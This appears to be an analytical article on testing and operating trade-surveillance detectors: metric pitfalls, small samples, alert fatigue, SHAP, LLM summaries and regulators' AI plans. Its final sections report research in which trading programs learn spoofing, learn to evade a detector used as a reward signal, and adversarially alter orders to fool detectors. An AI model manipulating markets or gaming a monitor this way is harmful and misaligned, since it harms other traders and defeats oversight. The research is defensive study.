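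Running two systems doesn't reveal manipulation that both miss. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases is unlikely to find it either. At the 0.5 threshold, only ten of the broker's 990,000 unflagged account-days are manipulative, so a sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of containing one. Sampling just below the threshold works better. If the broker uses 0.7, about 8,000 account-days score between 0.5 and 0.7, and 20 of them are manipulative, so a sample of 500 should contain about one. This can show that the threshold is too high, but it can't find manipulation that the detector scores as normal.

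### Scores that random guessing can earn

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds with a curve. A ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and a precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate looks close to perfect on a ROC curve. On a precision-recall curve, the same detector is near the bottom because its precision is only 0.9%, which is closer to what analysts will experience.

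The precision-recall curve depends on the base rate, so the test data need a realistic proportion of manipulation cases. Where that isn't possible, the formula above can convert the result to a realistic base rate. Chen and Hybinette's autoencoder raised 31 alerts on the 199 days that SEBI hadn't named, which is a false positive rate of 16% if all those days were innocent. Its precision was 24% because about one test day in 21 was a named day. In a market with one manipulated day in a thousand, the same detector would have a precision of about 0.6%.

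Testers also have to decide what counts as detecting an episode that lasts many time steps. Many studies of anomaly detection use point adjustment, which treats every step of an episode as flagged if the detector flagged any of them. According to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), the idea is that one warning is enough for a person to examine the whole episode. In an example from *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025), a detector flags one step of a seven-step anomaly, and point adjustment raises its recall from about 14% to 100%.

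The adjustment inflates precision as well. Suppose a record of 10,000 time steps includes five episodes of 200 steps each, and a detector flags 2% of all steps at random. It flags about 20 steps inside the episodes and 180 outside them. Without adjustment, its recall is 2%, its precision is 10%, and its F1 score is 0.03. But it has probably hit each episode at least once. After adjustment, all 1,000 steps inside the episodes count as correctly flagged, so recall is 100%, precision is 1,000 / 1,180, or 85%, and F1 is 0.92.

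*A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that random guessing can beat leading models on point-adjusted F1. This is mostly due to long episodes, since a random guess is more likely to land somewhere in a long episode than in a short one.

For surveillance, it makes more sense to count whole episodes. The random detector would get credit for finding five, but analysts would also have to check its 180 or so false flags, so its precision would be about 3%. *Navigating the Metric Maze* recommends a composite F-score, which counts recall by episode but precision by time step. The random detector scores 0.18 on this measure. When speed matters, as with stolen brokerage accounts, the test can also require the first flag to come within a set time of the episode's start.

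Counting by day, as Chen and Hybinette do, has a milder version of the flaw, because an alert on a named day counts as correct even if the minutes that triggered it had nothing to do with the alleged manipulation.

Newer metrics can also fail if researchers run a detector several times and report the best result. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested this on six general anomaly detection benchmarks, none of which concern market manipulation. After a single run, a random detector rarely came close to the best real one on any of the newer metrics. But when Lyu took the best of about ten runs, the random detector reached 90% of the best real detector's score on a quarter of the data series for metrics based on ROC curves. Its scores on metrics based on precision-recall curves barely changed on five of the six benchmarks, however many runs Lyu allowed, because a random detector's average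 precision stays close to the base rate.

### How little ten cases prove

Chen and Hybinette's autoencoder found all ten of the days that SEBI named in 2024, but that doesn't mean it would find every such day. A detector that catches 93% of them would find ten out of ten about half the time. One that catches 72% would do so about 4% of the time, since 0.72^10 is 0.037. When a detector finds all *n* known cases, a common formula for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) is:

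lower limit = n / (n + 3.84)

For ten cases the limit is 72%. To push it up to 95%, the detector would have to find 73 out of 73.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but these were ten days of trading by one firm, which SEBI says used two strategies. They are little evidence of how the detector would do against anyone else. In an earlier run with different settings, some of the models found more of the days and others found fewer, so a lead of one or two days shouldn't decide which model a firm buys.

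Vendors' figures need the same treatment. Nasdaq (2025) announced that a pilot with Saudi Arabia's market regulator had achieved "80% pump-and-dump detection accuracy". According to the announcement, the system identified 80% of the schemes in a historical sample, which is recall. The announcement doesn't give the number of false alarms, which matters because a system that flagged every share every day would have identified every scheme. It doesn't give the sample size either. If there were ten schemes, true recall could plausibly be from 49% to 94%, and if there were 100, from 71% to 87%.

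### Alerts that nobody has confirmed

Chen and Hybinette count the autoencoder's 31 alerts on unlisted days as false alarms. They call the resulting precision a floor, since unlabelled manipulation can only make the measured figure too low. If ten of those 31 days were manipulated, the true precision would be 20 out of 41, or 49%.

But it can make recall too high. If there were 30 more manipulated days that SEBI didn't name, and the autoencoder flagged ten of them, it would have found 20 of 40, a recall of 50% instead of 100%. The floor also depends on the named days being manipulated, which Jane Street disputes. If the firm wins its case, the ten alerts that counted as correct could become false alarms.

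The true figure may also be no higher than the floor. Chen and Hybinette offer some evidence that it might be higher. They used a method called SHAP to divide each alert's score among the three measurements the model received. On average, the option's price accounted for 40.5%, implied volatility for 39.0% and the speed of Delta for 20.5%. The mix for the unlisted alerts was almost the same as for SEBI's days, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical proportions.

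That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the similarity between two sets of three positive numbers is rarely low. A different mix of 60%, 20% and 20% would still score 0.91 against the average. The comparison also covered only days that the model had flagged, and the model is likely to flag days for similar reasons whether or not anyone was manipulating the market. Chen and Hybinette acknowledge that the shared profile could describe extreme days in general. To find out whether the flagged days involved manipulation, someone with records that identify the traders would have to investigate all 31 days or a random sample of them.

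### How nine banks test their models

In 2023 the FCA looked at how nine investment banks test their models for detecting the front running of client orders. Most had a formal procedure that set out how often to test, which parts of the model to review and how. The others had a semi-formal process or none. Most banks ran some kind of test every year, and some tested more often where they judged the risk of abuse higher.

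The banks ran four types of test. Suppose a client asks to buy 100,000 shares, and 20 seconds later a trader at the bank buys 2,000 for the bank's own account before carrying out the client's order. The alert goes off if the bank's purchase came within a minute of the client's order and was for at least 1,000 shares. A calibration test checks whether a minute and 1,000 shares are sensible limits. A logic test checks whether the rule would also catch a trader who bought futures on the share instead. A code test checks that the software does what the rule says, and a data test checks that orders taken by telephone reach the system with the right time.

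About half of the banks concentrated on calibration, and they often did it more frequently than the other tests. Calibration alone may not be enough. At the European bank in ION's data, the system raised 9,272 front-running alarms in a year, and the bank reported none of them. Perhaps nobody there was front running, or perhaps the alarms were set up to detect the wrong thing. Adjusting the limits would change the number of alarms but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Running made-up cases that should set off an alarm would test the system directly.

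The FCA notes that it looked at only one type of alert at nine firms. It published no figures for how much front running the models catch, so the review describes how the banks test their models but not how well the models work.

According to Thought Networks' *Expert insights on surveillance in the age of AI*, an undated summary of an industry roundtable, some firms said the FCA had begun to question low numbers of spoofing and front-running alerts. The firms objected that alert volume is a poor measure of surveillance. They have a point, because a low count can come from a precise detector or a broken one. But such questions give firms a reason to keep thresholds low and tolerate false alarms, unless they can show by testing that a system with fewer alerts still catches what it should.

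### Claims of 70–80% fewer false alarms

Firms at the same roundtable said that some vendors suggest machine learning can cut false positives by 70–80%, but that vendors can overestimate the reduction. One reason is that vendors often demonstrate their products on artificial data, and the results change on real trading data.

A claimed reduction in false alarms, even an accurate one, is meaningful only if recall stays the same. In the table of thresholds, moving from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts false alarms by 80%, from 9,999 to 2,000, without any new technology, but it also misses 20 more real cases. If recall stayed the same, an 80% cut would raise precision from 0.9% to 4.3%. That would save the analysts a lot of work but still leave 22 false alarms for every real case detected.

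NICE Actimize reports a 68% drop in false positives at a large European bank, but only for the first alert the bank changed. The bank did this by setting separate thresholds for different shares, exchanges and clients, and by comparing clients with their own trading history. None of that requires machine learning, so a vendor who compares a new model with a badly adjusted old system may be crediting the model with gains that adjusting the old system would also have produced. In the case study, NICE Actimize doesn't say whether the new settings missed anything.

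ION gives more detail than most vendors. Its classifier, a random forest trained on a bank's past decisions, cut the alarms needing review from about 30,000 a month to 2,593, a reduction of 91%. It would have closed about 10.5 of the roughly 200 alarms a month that the bank's staff reported to regulators, or about 5% of them. Precision rose from 0.7% to about 7%. Half of the missed alarms involved insider trading or painting the tape (trading to create an impression of activity).

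The classifier would be a large improvement if it worked as well on future alarms, but the random splits make that doubtful. It would also close about 126 alarms a year that staff considered suspicious enough to report. The bank could avoid this by using the score only to decide which alarms to review first, as long as staff still review the rest, but that would save less work. The classifier can also learn only from what staff chose to report. They reported no front running, so it has no examples of front-running alarms worth keeping open and will probably close them all.

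An independent comparison would need several vendors to run their systems on the same records, with the same known cases. The FCA came close in 2024, when it gave nine teams a terabyte of pseudonymised market data and three months to build surveillance tools, some meant to reduce false positives. *Market Abuse Surveillance TechSprint* describes each team's approach and links to the presentations but gives no error rates.

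## Reviewing alerts with people, explanations and language models

Once a firm has set its threshold, an analyst has to decide whether the trading behind each alert was innocent. The analyst may have 20 minutes to do this, whereas the tribunal in the Mizuho case had the traders' testimony and years of preparation.

### From an alert to a decision

When an alert flags the trader who sold 500 shares and then cancelled buy orders for 5,000, the analyst first checks that the alert is correct, because a data feed that merges two customers under one code can trigger an alert when nobody was spoofing. The analyst then replays the order book, looks up the customer's business and trading history, and searches for news that might explain the cancellations. If the trader works at the firm, the analyst can also read their messages, listen to their calls and interview them. If the trader is a client,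 the analyst has much less information and must not reveal that the firm may report them. The analyst either closes the alert with a written reason or passes it to a senior colleague, who decides whether the firm should report it.

One episode rarely shows whether a trader meant to manipulate the price, because honest buyers cancel orders too. Reviewers can learn more by working out what each explanation predicts and checking other days. If the trader did want the 5,000 shares and gave up when the price rose, as they might claim, they should have bought the shares on some days when the price did not move. They should also have placed large buy orders about as often when they had nothing to sell as when they did. Mizuho's staff made a similar comparison and found evidence on both sides.

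A rough calculation shows how much evidence an analyst needs. For the broker with 50,000 accounts, a threshold of 0.7 produces 2,070 alerts a month, of which 70 are real, so each alert starts with a 3.4% chance of being real. Suppose that 60% of spoofers cancel within two seconds of their small order filling, and that 5% of the innocent traders who set off alerts do the same. A cancellation that quick multiplies the odds that the alert is real by 12, which raises the chance to 30%. A second, equally strong piece of evidence would raise it to 83%, but only if it is independent of the first. A high cancellation ratio mostly repeats what the quick cancellation already showed, whereas a recorded call about the orders is new information.

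### Long runs of false alarms

Reviewing those 2,070 alerts at 20 minutes each takes 690 hours, a month's work for about five analysts. Each analyst sees a real case about once every day and a half. With a threshold of 0.5, each would see one about once a week.

People become worse at noticing things they seldom see. Compliance departments rarely publish their analysts' error rates, so the measurements come from other fields. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures resembling airport X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept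 a computer's reminder with each additional reminder in the same patient visit.

If analysts missed 30% of the real cases the detector flagged, the broker would catch 49 of its 100 manipulative account-days instead of 70. A test of the detector alone would still show a recall of 70%. The true loss may be smaller, since an analyst has minutes instead of seconds and can ask a colleague.

Fatigue may also have contributed at the European bank in ION's data, where staff reported none of the front-running alarms, though the figures can't show whether it did. After many false alarms, an analyst would naturally expect the next one to be false too.

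Surveillance teams could copy a remedy from airport security, where screening machines sometimes add the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners then see weapons more often, and the airport can measure how many they miss. A firm could mix old confirmed cases into the alert queue, with the names and dates changed. If analysts wrongly closed six of 20 planted cases, the firm would know that it had a problem, although the true miss rate could be anywhere from 15% to 52%.

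### Deferring to the score

Analysts may also trust the model too much, though the clearest measurement again comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 45%.

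Deferring to the model's score probably does the most damage when the score is low. An analyst who wrongly accepts a low score closes the alert, and normally nobody looks at it again, whereas a case with a wrongly accepted high score passes to a senior colleague who may notice the mistake. A firm can reduce the risk by asking analysts to record their own view before they see the score. This takes longer but gives the firm an independent opinion to compare with the model's.

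### How SHAP divides a score

An explanation of the score might help an analyst decide when to distrust it. SHAP values, a common kind of explanation, divide a model's score among its inputs.

Suppose a model scores episodes using the cancellation ratio, the trade on the opposite side and the distance from the best price. The average episode scores 0.10, and the one under review scores 0.82. SHAP divides the difference, 0.72, among the three inputs.

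To do this, the software works out what the model would score if it knew only some of the inputs. It fills in the others with values from a background sample of other episodes and averages the results. Three inputs give eight combinations. The scores here are invented:

| Inputs the model knows | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Cancellation ratio | 0.16 |
| Opposite-side trade | 0.13 |
| Distance | 0.10 |
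| Cancellation ratio and opposite-side trade | 0.70 |
| Cancellation ratio and distance | 0.22 |
| Opposite-side trade and distance | 0.13 |
| All three | 0.82 |

The cancellation ratio adds 0.06 if the software reveals it first, but 0.57 if it reveals it just after the opposite-side trade. Many honest traders cancel a lot, so the ratio means little until the model also knows about the sale. SHAP deals with this by averaging over all six orders in which the software could reveal the inputs. For the cancellation ratio, that gives:

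(0.06 + 0.06 + 0.57 + 0.12 + 0.69 + 0.69) / 6 = 0.365

The same calculation gives 0.305 for the opposite-side trade and 0.05 for the distance, and the three values add up to 0.72. In general, for *n* inputs:

SHAP value of input *i* = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v* is the model's score using only the inputs in that set. The number of combinations doubles with each added input. The 22 inputs in Chen and Hybinette's wider test on US shares give 4,194,304 combinations, so software usually estimates the values for models of that size.

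In this example, an analyst using the SHAP values would sensibly check the cancellations and the sale first. But the values explain the model's score, not the trader's behaviour, and they depend on the background sample. If that sample contained only market makers, who cancel about 96% of their shares, a cancellation ratio of 91% would be unremarkable and its SHAP value could be close to zero.

Explanations can also make people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether or not it is right. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where people received AI advice on tasks such as judging the tone of reviews and answering law school admission questions.

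### Similar explanations and missing labels

Chen and Hybinette found nearly the same mix of SHAP values on the 31 days that the autoencoder flagged but SEBI did not list as on the days SEBI listed, with a similarity of 0.99. They consider this consistent with missing labels.

The similarity would count as evidence only if innocent alerts looked different, and there is little reason to expect that from a detector with three inputs. The autoencoder raises an alert when it reconstructs those inputs poorly, and a volatile day disturbs the option's price and implied volatility whatever the cause. Those two inputs accounted for most of the SHAP values. The speed of Delta, which Chen and Hybinette designed to capture the alleged manipulation, accounted for only about a fifth.

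The two alerts during India's election results are a useful check because both share the profile, even though the news seems enough to explain the trading. Chen and Hybinette leave open whether somebody also manipulated the market on those days.

The similarity measure also ignores size, so a mild day and an extreme one get a similarity of 1 if their proportions match. The profiles are also based on small samples. Chen and Hybinette calculated exact SHAP values for 64 of the roughly 25,000 rows in each alert day, where a row is one option in one minute. On 17 January 2024, the index's first sharp rise took about eight minutes of a 375-minute session. If the 64 rows covered that session evenly, only one or two would fall in those minutes, and the profile would mostly describe the rest of the day.

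A better test would be to take ordinary days, enlarge the index's movements, reprice the options and run the same detector. If it flagged those artificial days with a similarity of 0.99, the result on the unlisted days would not change the odds of manipulation. If the artificial days scored much lower, there would be a stronger case that the unlisted days were manipulated but never labelled. For now, I think the shared profile is better evidence of how the detector behaves than of what happened on the 31 days.

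### What language models add

Reviewing alerts involves a lot of reading, much of which language models can do quickly. Older systems search traders' messages for words on a list, such as "spoof", so they can miss a message like "put some size on the bid for me". A language model can flag that message by its meaning, and software can then show it next to the trader's orders from the same minute.

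To summarize a case, the software gives the language model the alert, the orders, the customer's history and earlier reviews, and asks for a short account. This saves the analyst time, but the analyst may not notice what the account leaves out. For example, if a summary of the Mizuho review omitted that a third of the large orders had no small order opposite them, it would sound much more damning, even if every statement in it were true.

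Models also get facts wrong. A model might write that the trader cancelled the buy orders and then sold, when the sale came first, which reverses the most important part of the evidence. If a summary contains 20 facts and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, about 18% of summaries will contain at least one mistake.

Few measured error rates exist for language models in trade surveillance. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) tested commercial legal research tools that search a database of documents before answering. The tools gave false answers, or cited documents that didn't support their answers, on 17% to 33% of questions. Newer models probably do better, but a firm needs the rate for its own model on its own cases. It can measure this by having the model summarise 200 closed cases and checking every fact against the records. It can also have ordinary software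 calculate the numbers and times, and require the model to attach the relevant order or message to each statement.

Language models can also draft the report that goes to a senior colleague or a regulator. If a fluent draft begins with a conclusion, the analyst may accept it too readily. The analyst can test the conclusion more easily when the draft presents the evidence first, alongside the best innocent explanation.

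Ranking alerts leaves the decision to a person, but a low rank can have the same effect as closing the alert. If the team has time for 350 alerts and the model ranks a real case 900th, nobody will review it. Suppose a model clears 800 of 1,000 alerts and five of those 800 involved manipulation. An analyst who rechecks a random 200 of the 800 has about a 76% chance of finding at least one of the five. Without rechecks, the firm would never learn of the mistakes, and a model later trained on these decisions would learn to repeat them.

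### What regulators are running and planning

South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service (FSS) announced on 20 August that it had built a system to monitor cryptocurrency markets. According to Crowdfund Insider's *South Korea Deploys AI enabled System to Detect Crypto Market Manipulation* (2026), the system looks for "racehorse" schemes, in which a price rises sharply in a short time, and "cage" schemes, which involve coins with temporary limits on deposits or withdrawals. Generative AI then searches exchange notices and news for an innocent explanation. If the search finds none and the pattern looks like manipulation, the FSS asks the exchange for detailed trading records. Generative AI later drafts a review report, which investigators examine before deciding whether to open a formal investigation.

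I would worry most about the search for an innocent reason, because it happens before anyone has the detailed records. Pump-and-dump organisers spread good news about the coins they are selling, so the model could find the manipulator's own story and use it as the explanation. Press accounts of the launch give no error rates and don't mention anyone rechecking the price rises that the model attributes to innocent causes.

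The system also tests trading volumes against Benford's law, a pattern found in many collections of numbers, in which about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. Invented volumes often break this pattern. A legitimate program that always trades 500 coins might break it too, so a reviewer has to find out who was trading. The FSS uses autoencoders and isolation forests alongside this test.

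To check online promotion, the system converts videos and posts into text, and generative AI assesses whether they encourage illegal trading. The Asia Business Daily's *Unfair Coin Trading, No More* describes one target, the "leading room", where an organiser may buy a coin before promoting it. An FSS representative told the newspaper that the agency wants to respond quickly "even with limited personnel".

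An earlier part of the system finds the suspicious period by scanning every possible interval, from seconds to months, according to Jun (2026), in *Korea bolsters AI capabilities to tackle crypto market manipulation*. This avoids having to choose a time scale, but it also makes extreme results easy to find. A single day divided into minutes contains 1,037,520 intervals, and the most extreme of them will look odd even for an honestly traded coin. An investigator should compare the flagged interval with the most extreme interval on quiet days, not with a typical one.

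The FSS investigated 20 cryptocurrency cases in the year to August and referred 18 to criminal investigators, according to a Korean press report (성, 2026, *이찬진 금감원장 1년…AI로 주가조작 잡고 운용사 주주권 강화*). These figures predate the August launch, so they provide a baseline but no evidence about the new system.

A larger project covers the wider capital market. The FSS has chosen the technology company LG CNS to build an "AI investigator" for about 4.5 billion won, with full use planned for 2028, according to a Taiwanese press report, *南韓金融監督院引進AI偵查系統 2028年全面打擊市場不法* (何, 2026). The system is meant to map linked accounts, suggest what evidence to collect next, rank tips, summarise recordings and draft investigation reports. The FSS will run it on a closed network and won't allow models that depend on an outside cloud service, because the training data will include confidential material from past investigations.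 The model should learn from that material how investigators work, but it will also pick up their habits, such as rarely pursuing certain kinds of manipulation.

In the US, CFTC chairman Michael Selig said on 20 October that the agency was building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). Its pilots in 2024 included a machine-learning tool to identify spoofing and a generative AI project, FedScoop reported. The agency has fewer people to follow up what such tools find. Compared with its averages for the previous ten years, its staff was 21% smaller by the end of 2025 and it brought nearly 80% fewer enforcement actions that year, according to NPR's *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks* (2026). Selig told Congress in April that the agency was running "more efficiently and effectively than ever before", FedScoop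 reported. Staff losses alone seem unlikely to explain such a steep fall in enforcement, and a better detector wouldn't reverse it unless the agency chose to bring the cases.

The UK's plans are less advanced. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA's chief executive, Rathi (2026), said in June that the regulator was exploring AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own, as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026), a draft speech for 22 October goes further, suggesting that agents could review cases, bring together firms' returns and intelligence, and point out gaps to staff. The draft has no timetable and leaves judgements about possible AI-driven manipulation to specialists.

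In *Composing the future*, Holland (2025), the FCA's director of market oversight, also said that a human in the loop is essential and that firms are responsible for their AI models. The radiology results suggest that a person's presence isn't much protection by itself. The person also needs time, access to the original records and the freedom to disagree with the model.

Other regulators are adopting similar tools. The French regulator, the AMF (2026), uses AI to help detect fraud, monitor markets and analyse regulatory documents. But only two in ten supervisory authorities described their adoption of AI as advanced, and financial firms are adopting it at more than twice the rate of regulators, according to a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance study reported by PYMNTS.

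The 2026 oversight report from FINRA, which regulates US brokers, is the first to give generative AI its own topic (FINRA, 2025). The report creates no new legal requirements. It says member firms most commonly use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them. It warns that AI agents may act without a person's approval or beyond the authority their user intended, and that their reasoning can be hard to trace afterwards. The practices it describes include having people check outputs for errors and bias, logging prompts and outputs, and recording which version of a model a firm used and when. With those records, a firm that discovers a faulty version can find and re-examine every alert that version helped to close.

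## Keeping detectors useful as manipulators adapt

A detector learns from past trading, so it becomes less accurate as trading changes. Much of the change is innocent drift, as when volatility rises, an exchange alters its fees, or market makers install faster software and cancel more orders. Manipulators also respond to surveillance. Some give up, while others change their methods until they no longer trigger alerts.

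### What a fall in alerts can mean

Suppose the broker with 50,000 accounts, which had 2,070 alerts a month, now has 1,400. There are at least four possible causes:

| Cause | Scores | Confirmed cases | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The market has become calmer | Lower for nearly every kind of trader | About the same | Volatility and cancellations fall everywhere |
| Manipulators have stopped | Fewer very high scores | Fewer | Complaints and sudden price reversals become rarer |
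| Manipulators have adapted | Fewer very high scores, perhaps more just below the threshold | Fewer | Complaints and price reversals continue |
| A data feed has failed | None for one venue, client or product | Fewer | Message counts no longer match the venue's |

Deterrence and evasion look almost the same inside the surveillance system, so the firm needs outside evidence to tell them apart. Confirmed cases also arrive late. For example, the tribunal ruled on the Mizuho traders nine years after the trading.

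Firms often monitor drift by comparing current scores with those from the test period. A common measure, the population stability index, sorts the scores into bands and adds up the changes:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

By a common rule of thumb, a score distribution is stable if its population stability index is below 0.1. About 99% of the broker's account-days score below 0.5, 0.8% score between 0.5 and 0.7, and 0.2% score higher and trigger an alert. If the shares in the upper two bands both double, the analysts' work doubles too, but the index is only 0.007. The broker therefore has to track the highest scores separately.

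If half of the 70 manipulative account-days above the threshold dropped below it, alerts would fall from 2,070 to 2,035. That is well within ordinary monthly variation, so the change would be hard to notice from the number of alerts.

Comparing groups of customers can help show whether traders are adapting to surveillance. A calmer market affects nearly everybody at once, whereas a change limited to customers whom the broker has just questioned suggests a response to surveillance. Bunching just below an alert threshold is another clue. If a rule raises an alert when a trader's large orders are at least ten times the size of the small one, innocent traders have no reason to stay just under that ratio. If the firm used to record 40 episodes a month with a ratio between 9 and 10 and 35 with a ratio between 10 and 11, and now records 70 and 5, somebody has probably learned the limit.

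### What students did when detection carried a penalty

Nobody can count the manipulators who gave up in a real market, but Comerton-Forde and Putniņš could in their 2011 study, *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation*, because they ran the market in a laboratory. Groups of 12 students traded a share worth 20, 40 or 80 units, and each student was told one of these values that was not the true one. In some periods, one student secretly earned a reward for making the last price higher than the period's median price.

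Another version added a penalty. The chosen student could decline to trade. If the student traded and at least eight of the other 11 guessed that they had, the reward became a loss of the same size.

Students declined to manipulate the market in 7 of 32 periods (22%), though the true share could plausibly be between 11% and 39%. Those who went ahead traded less aggressively, making less than a quarter as many purchases at their busiest as manipulators who faced no penalty. A detector that counted aggressive purchases would have shown a steep fall in manipulation, although it still happened in 25 of the 32 periods.

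The gentler manipulation also did less damage. Without penalties, manipulators made the last price less accurate by about 10 units. With penalties, prices were about as accurate as in a market without manipulators. But liquidity did not recover, and the spread stayed about nine percentage points wider than in that market, where it averaged about 20% of the price. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš explain that penalties change manipulators' behavior immediately, but other traders offer better prices only once they believe the manipulation has stopped.

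The other students mostly became more suspicious when there were penalties, rather than better at noticing manipulation. With penalties, the share who reported manipulation rose from 49% to 65% when it had happened and from 43% to 58% when it had not, so the gap between the two rates stayed at about six points. A surveillance team that catches more cases after a change should check whether false alarms also rose before crediting the change.

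The penalty also shows what a detector has to achieve to deter anybody. If manipulation gains *G* when undetected and costs *F* when caught, and the chance of being caught is *p*, a trader who cares only about the average outcome will manipulate when:

p < G / (G + F)

In the laboratory the penalty *F* equalled the gain *G*, so the chance of being caught had to reach 50% to deter manipulation. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimate that for every manipulation of real closing prices that is prosecuted, more than 300 escape. On this basis, the penalty would have to be more than 300 times the gain. The multiple needed is probably lower, because bans and prison sentences also deter manipulators and most people dislike risk.

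*Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020) models an investor who faces the same trade-off, weighing the gains from spoofing against an expected fine. According to the abstract of a talk by Cartea (2020), the investor spoofs less as the fine grows, and does best not to spoof at all if the expected fine is large enough. The expected fine is the chance of being caught times the amount of the fine, so a regulator can raise it with better detection or larger fines.

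### A manipulator and a detector trained against each other

In the 2020 study *Market Manipulation*, Wang and Wellman let a manipulator and a detector respond to each other in a simulated market. They trained the detector to tell a spoofer's orders from a market maker's. They then trained a neural network to alter the spoofer's orders so that the detector would mistake them for the market maker's, with a penalty for changing them too much. Finally, they retrained the detector on the altered orders and repeated the cycle three times.

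In every round, the existing detector flagged fewer than 1% of the newly altered order streams, and the retrained detector flagged all of them. Without retraining, a nearly perfect detector can therefore become almost useless once manipulators adapt.

Avoiding detection made spoofing less effective and less profitable, however. Wang and Wellman fed the altered orders back into the simulated market and found that 50% of the original price distortion remained after one round, 30% after two and 22% after three. The market maker, which was not trying to manipulate anything, scored 15% on the same measure. The spoofer's average profit fell from 411 to 303, less than the 324 that the same trader made without spoofing. After the first round, though, the profit was still 362. Much of the danger lies in the period after manipulators have adapted once and before the firm has retrained its detector.

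The perfect detection rates would not carry over to a real market, because the detector only had to separate one spoofer from one market maker. Wang and Wellman could also retrain it on correctly labelled examples of each new version of the manipulation, because they had generated the examples themselves. A firm does not have such examples. The manipulator also had an unrealistic advantage, since it trained directly against the detector. Wang and Wellman say that a cleverer form of adaptation might preserve more of the manipulation's effect. They suggest generating altered versions in advance, so that a detector can learn from them before anyone tries them.

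### Trading programs that learn to manipulate

The manipulators discussed so far set out to deceive. A trading program can learn the same behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a reward for each result and gradually favours the actions that earn the most. If manipulation is profitable and nothing in the reward discourages it, the program may learn to manipulate.

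*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) modelled a trader who uses honest or spoofing trades to move between eight positions, each standing for a level of growth in a portfolio. When both kinds of trade cost 1 unit, spoofing was the best choice, or tied for best, in most positions. When spoofing cost 4.53 units, only honest trades were best. Making spoofing unreliable deterred it less. Even when it succeeded only one time in ten, it was still among the best choices in some positions. The researchers gave the trader ready-made spoofing trades and chose a layout in which manipulation could help, so the results show how incentives affect the choice to spoof, but not that a program would invent spoofing.

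David Byrd tested that in *Learning Not to Spoof*. He filled a simulated market with about a thousand traders, including ten fast ones that predict prices from the order book. He trained a detector on the orders of a spoofer he had written himself, using sequences of 20 actions. On test data, it missed one spoofing sequence and wrongly flagged 36 out of about half a million honest ones. Then he replaced the spoofer with programs that learned to maximise profit:

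| What the program could do | Detector's average score | Program's profit per day | Average result of the fast traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy, sell or wait | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Also place and cancel waiting orders | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| The same, with smaller rewards for suspicious trading | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| The same, with suspicious actions made less likely | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

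Nobody told the program in the second row to spoof, but its freedom to place and cancel orders was enough for it to learn spoofing. Byrd then used the detector to discourage this during training. In the third row, the program's reward for a profitable trade was:

reward = profit × (1 − detector's score)

A $100 profit earned with a score of 0.9 therefore counts as $10. In the fourth row, the software scored each possible action before the program acted and made high-scoring actions less likely.

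Byrd concludes that the guided programs stayed profitable without learning to spoof, but he defines spoofing as trading that gets a high score from his detector. The last column is a reason for caution. The guided programs earned about 50 times as much as the restricted one, and the fast traders, the usual victims of spoofing, lost nearly 50 times as much. The guided programs may have found an aggressive but honest strategy, or they may have learned a kind of manipulation that the detector misses. Like the altered spoofer in Wang and Wellman's experiment, they were rewarded in training for getting a low score from a detector.

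A firm that uses a detector to train a trading program should test the finished program with a different detector and measure the program's effect on other traders. Byrd recommends guiding a program with several detectors, because guidance can inhibit only the behaviour that a detector recognises.

### Manipulation as the best strategy

A broader result covers any program that learns the most profitable strategy. *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025), an Oxford thesis, models a market maker that is penalised for holding too many shares. The market maker can place small or large orders to buy or sell, trade at once or do nothing. None of these actions is manipulative by itself, but some sequences of them are.

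Manipulation can be profitable because other traders react to the order book. In Nasdaq data for April 2023, an order to sell Apple shares at the best offer had a 19% chance of trading within a second when buy orders made up most of the shares waiting at the best prices, and a 10% chance when sell orders did. A program whose large orders change that balance can profit from the difference. García Arenas finds that for all six stocks tested, a program would learn to manipulate for some range of penalties on holding shares. Manipulation becomes more common as the penalty shrinks or the spread widens.

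The result applies to a program that has found the best strategy, so it would become more relevant as learning algorithms improve. It assumes that other traders keep reacting as they did in April 2023, and the profit would shrink if they stopped trusting large orders. The model counts only the orders at the best prices, a weakness that Fabre and Challet criticise in earlier models.

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas found in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023) that two market makers whose programs learn while trading can come to benefit from each other's spoofing. The firms would not have agreed to this, so an investigator would find no messages between them arranging it.

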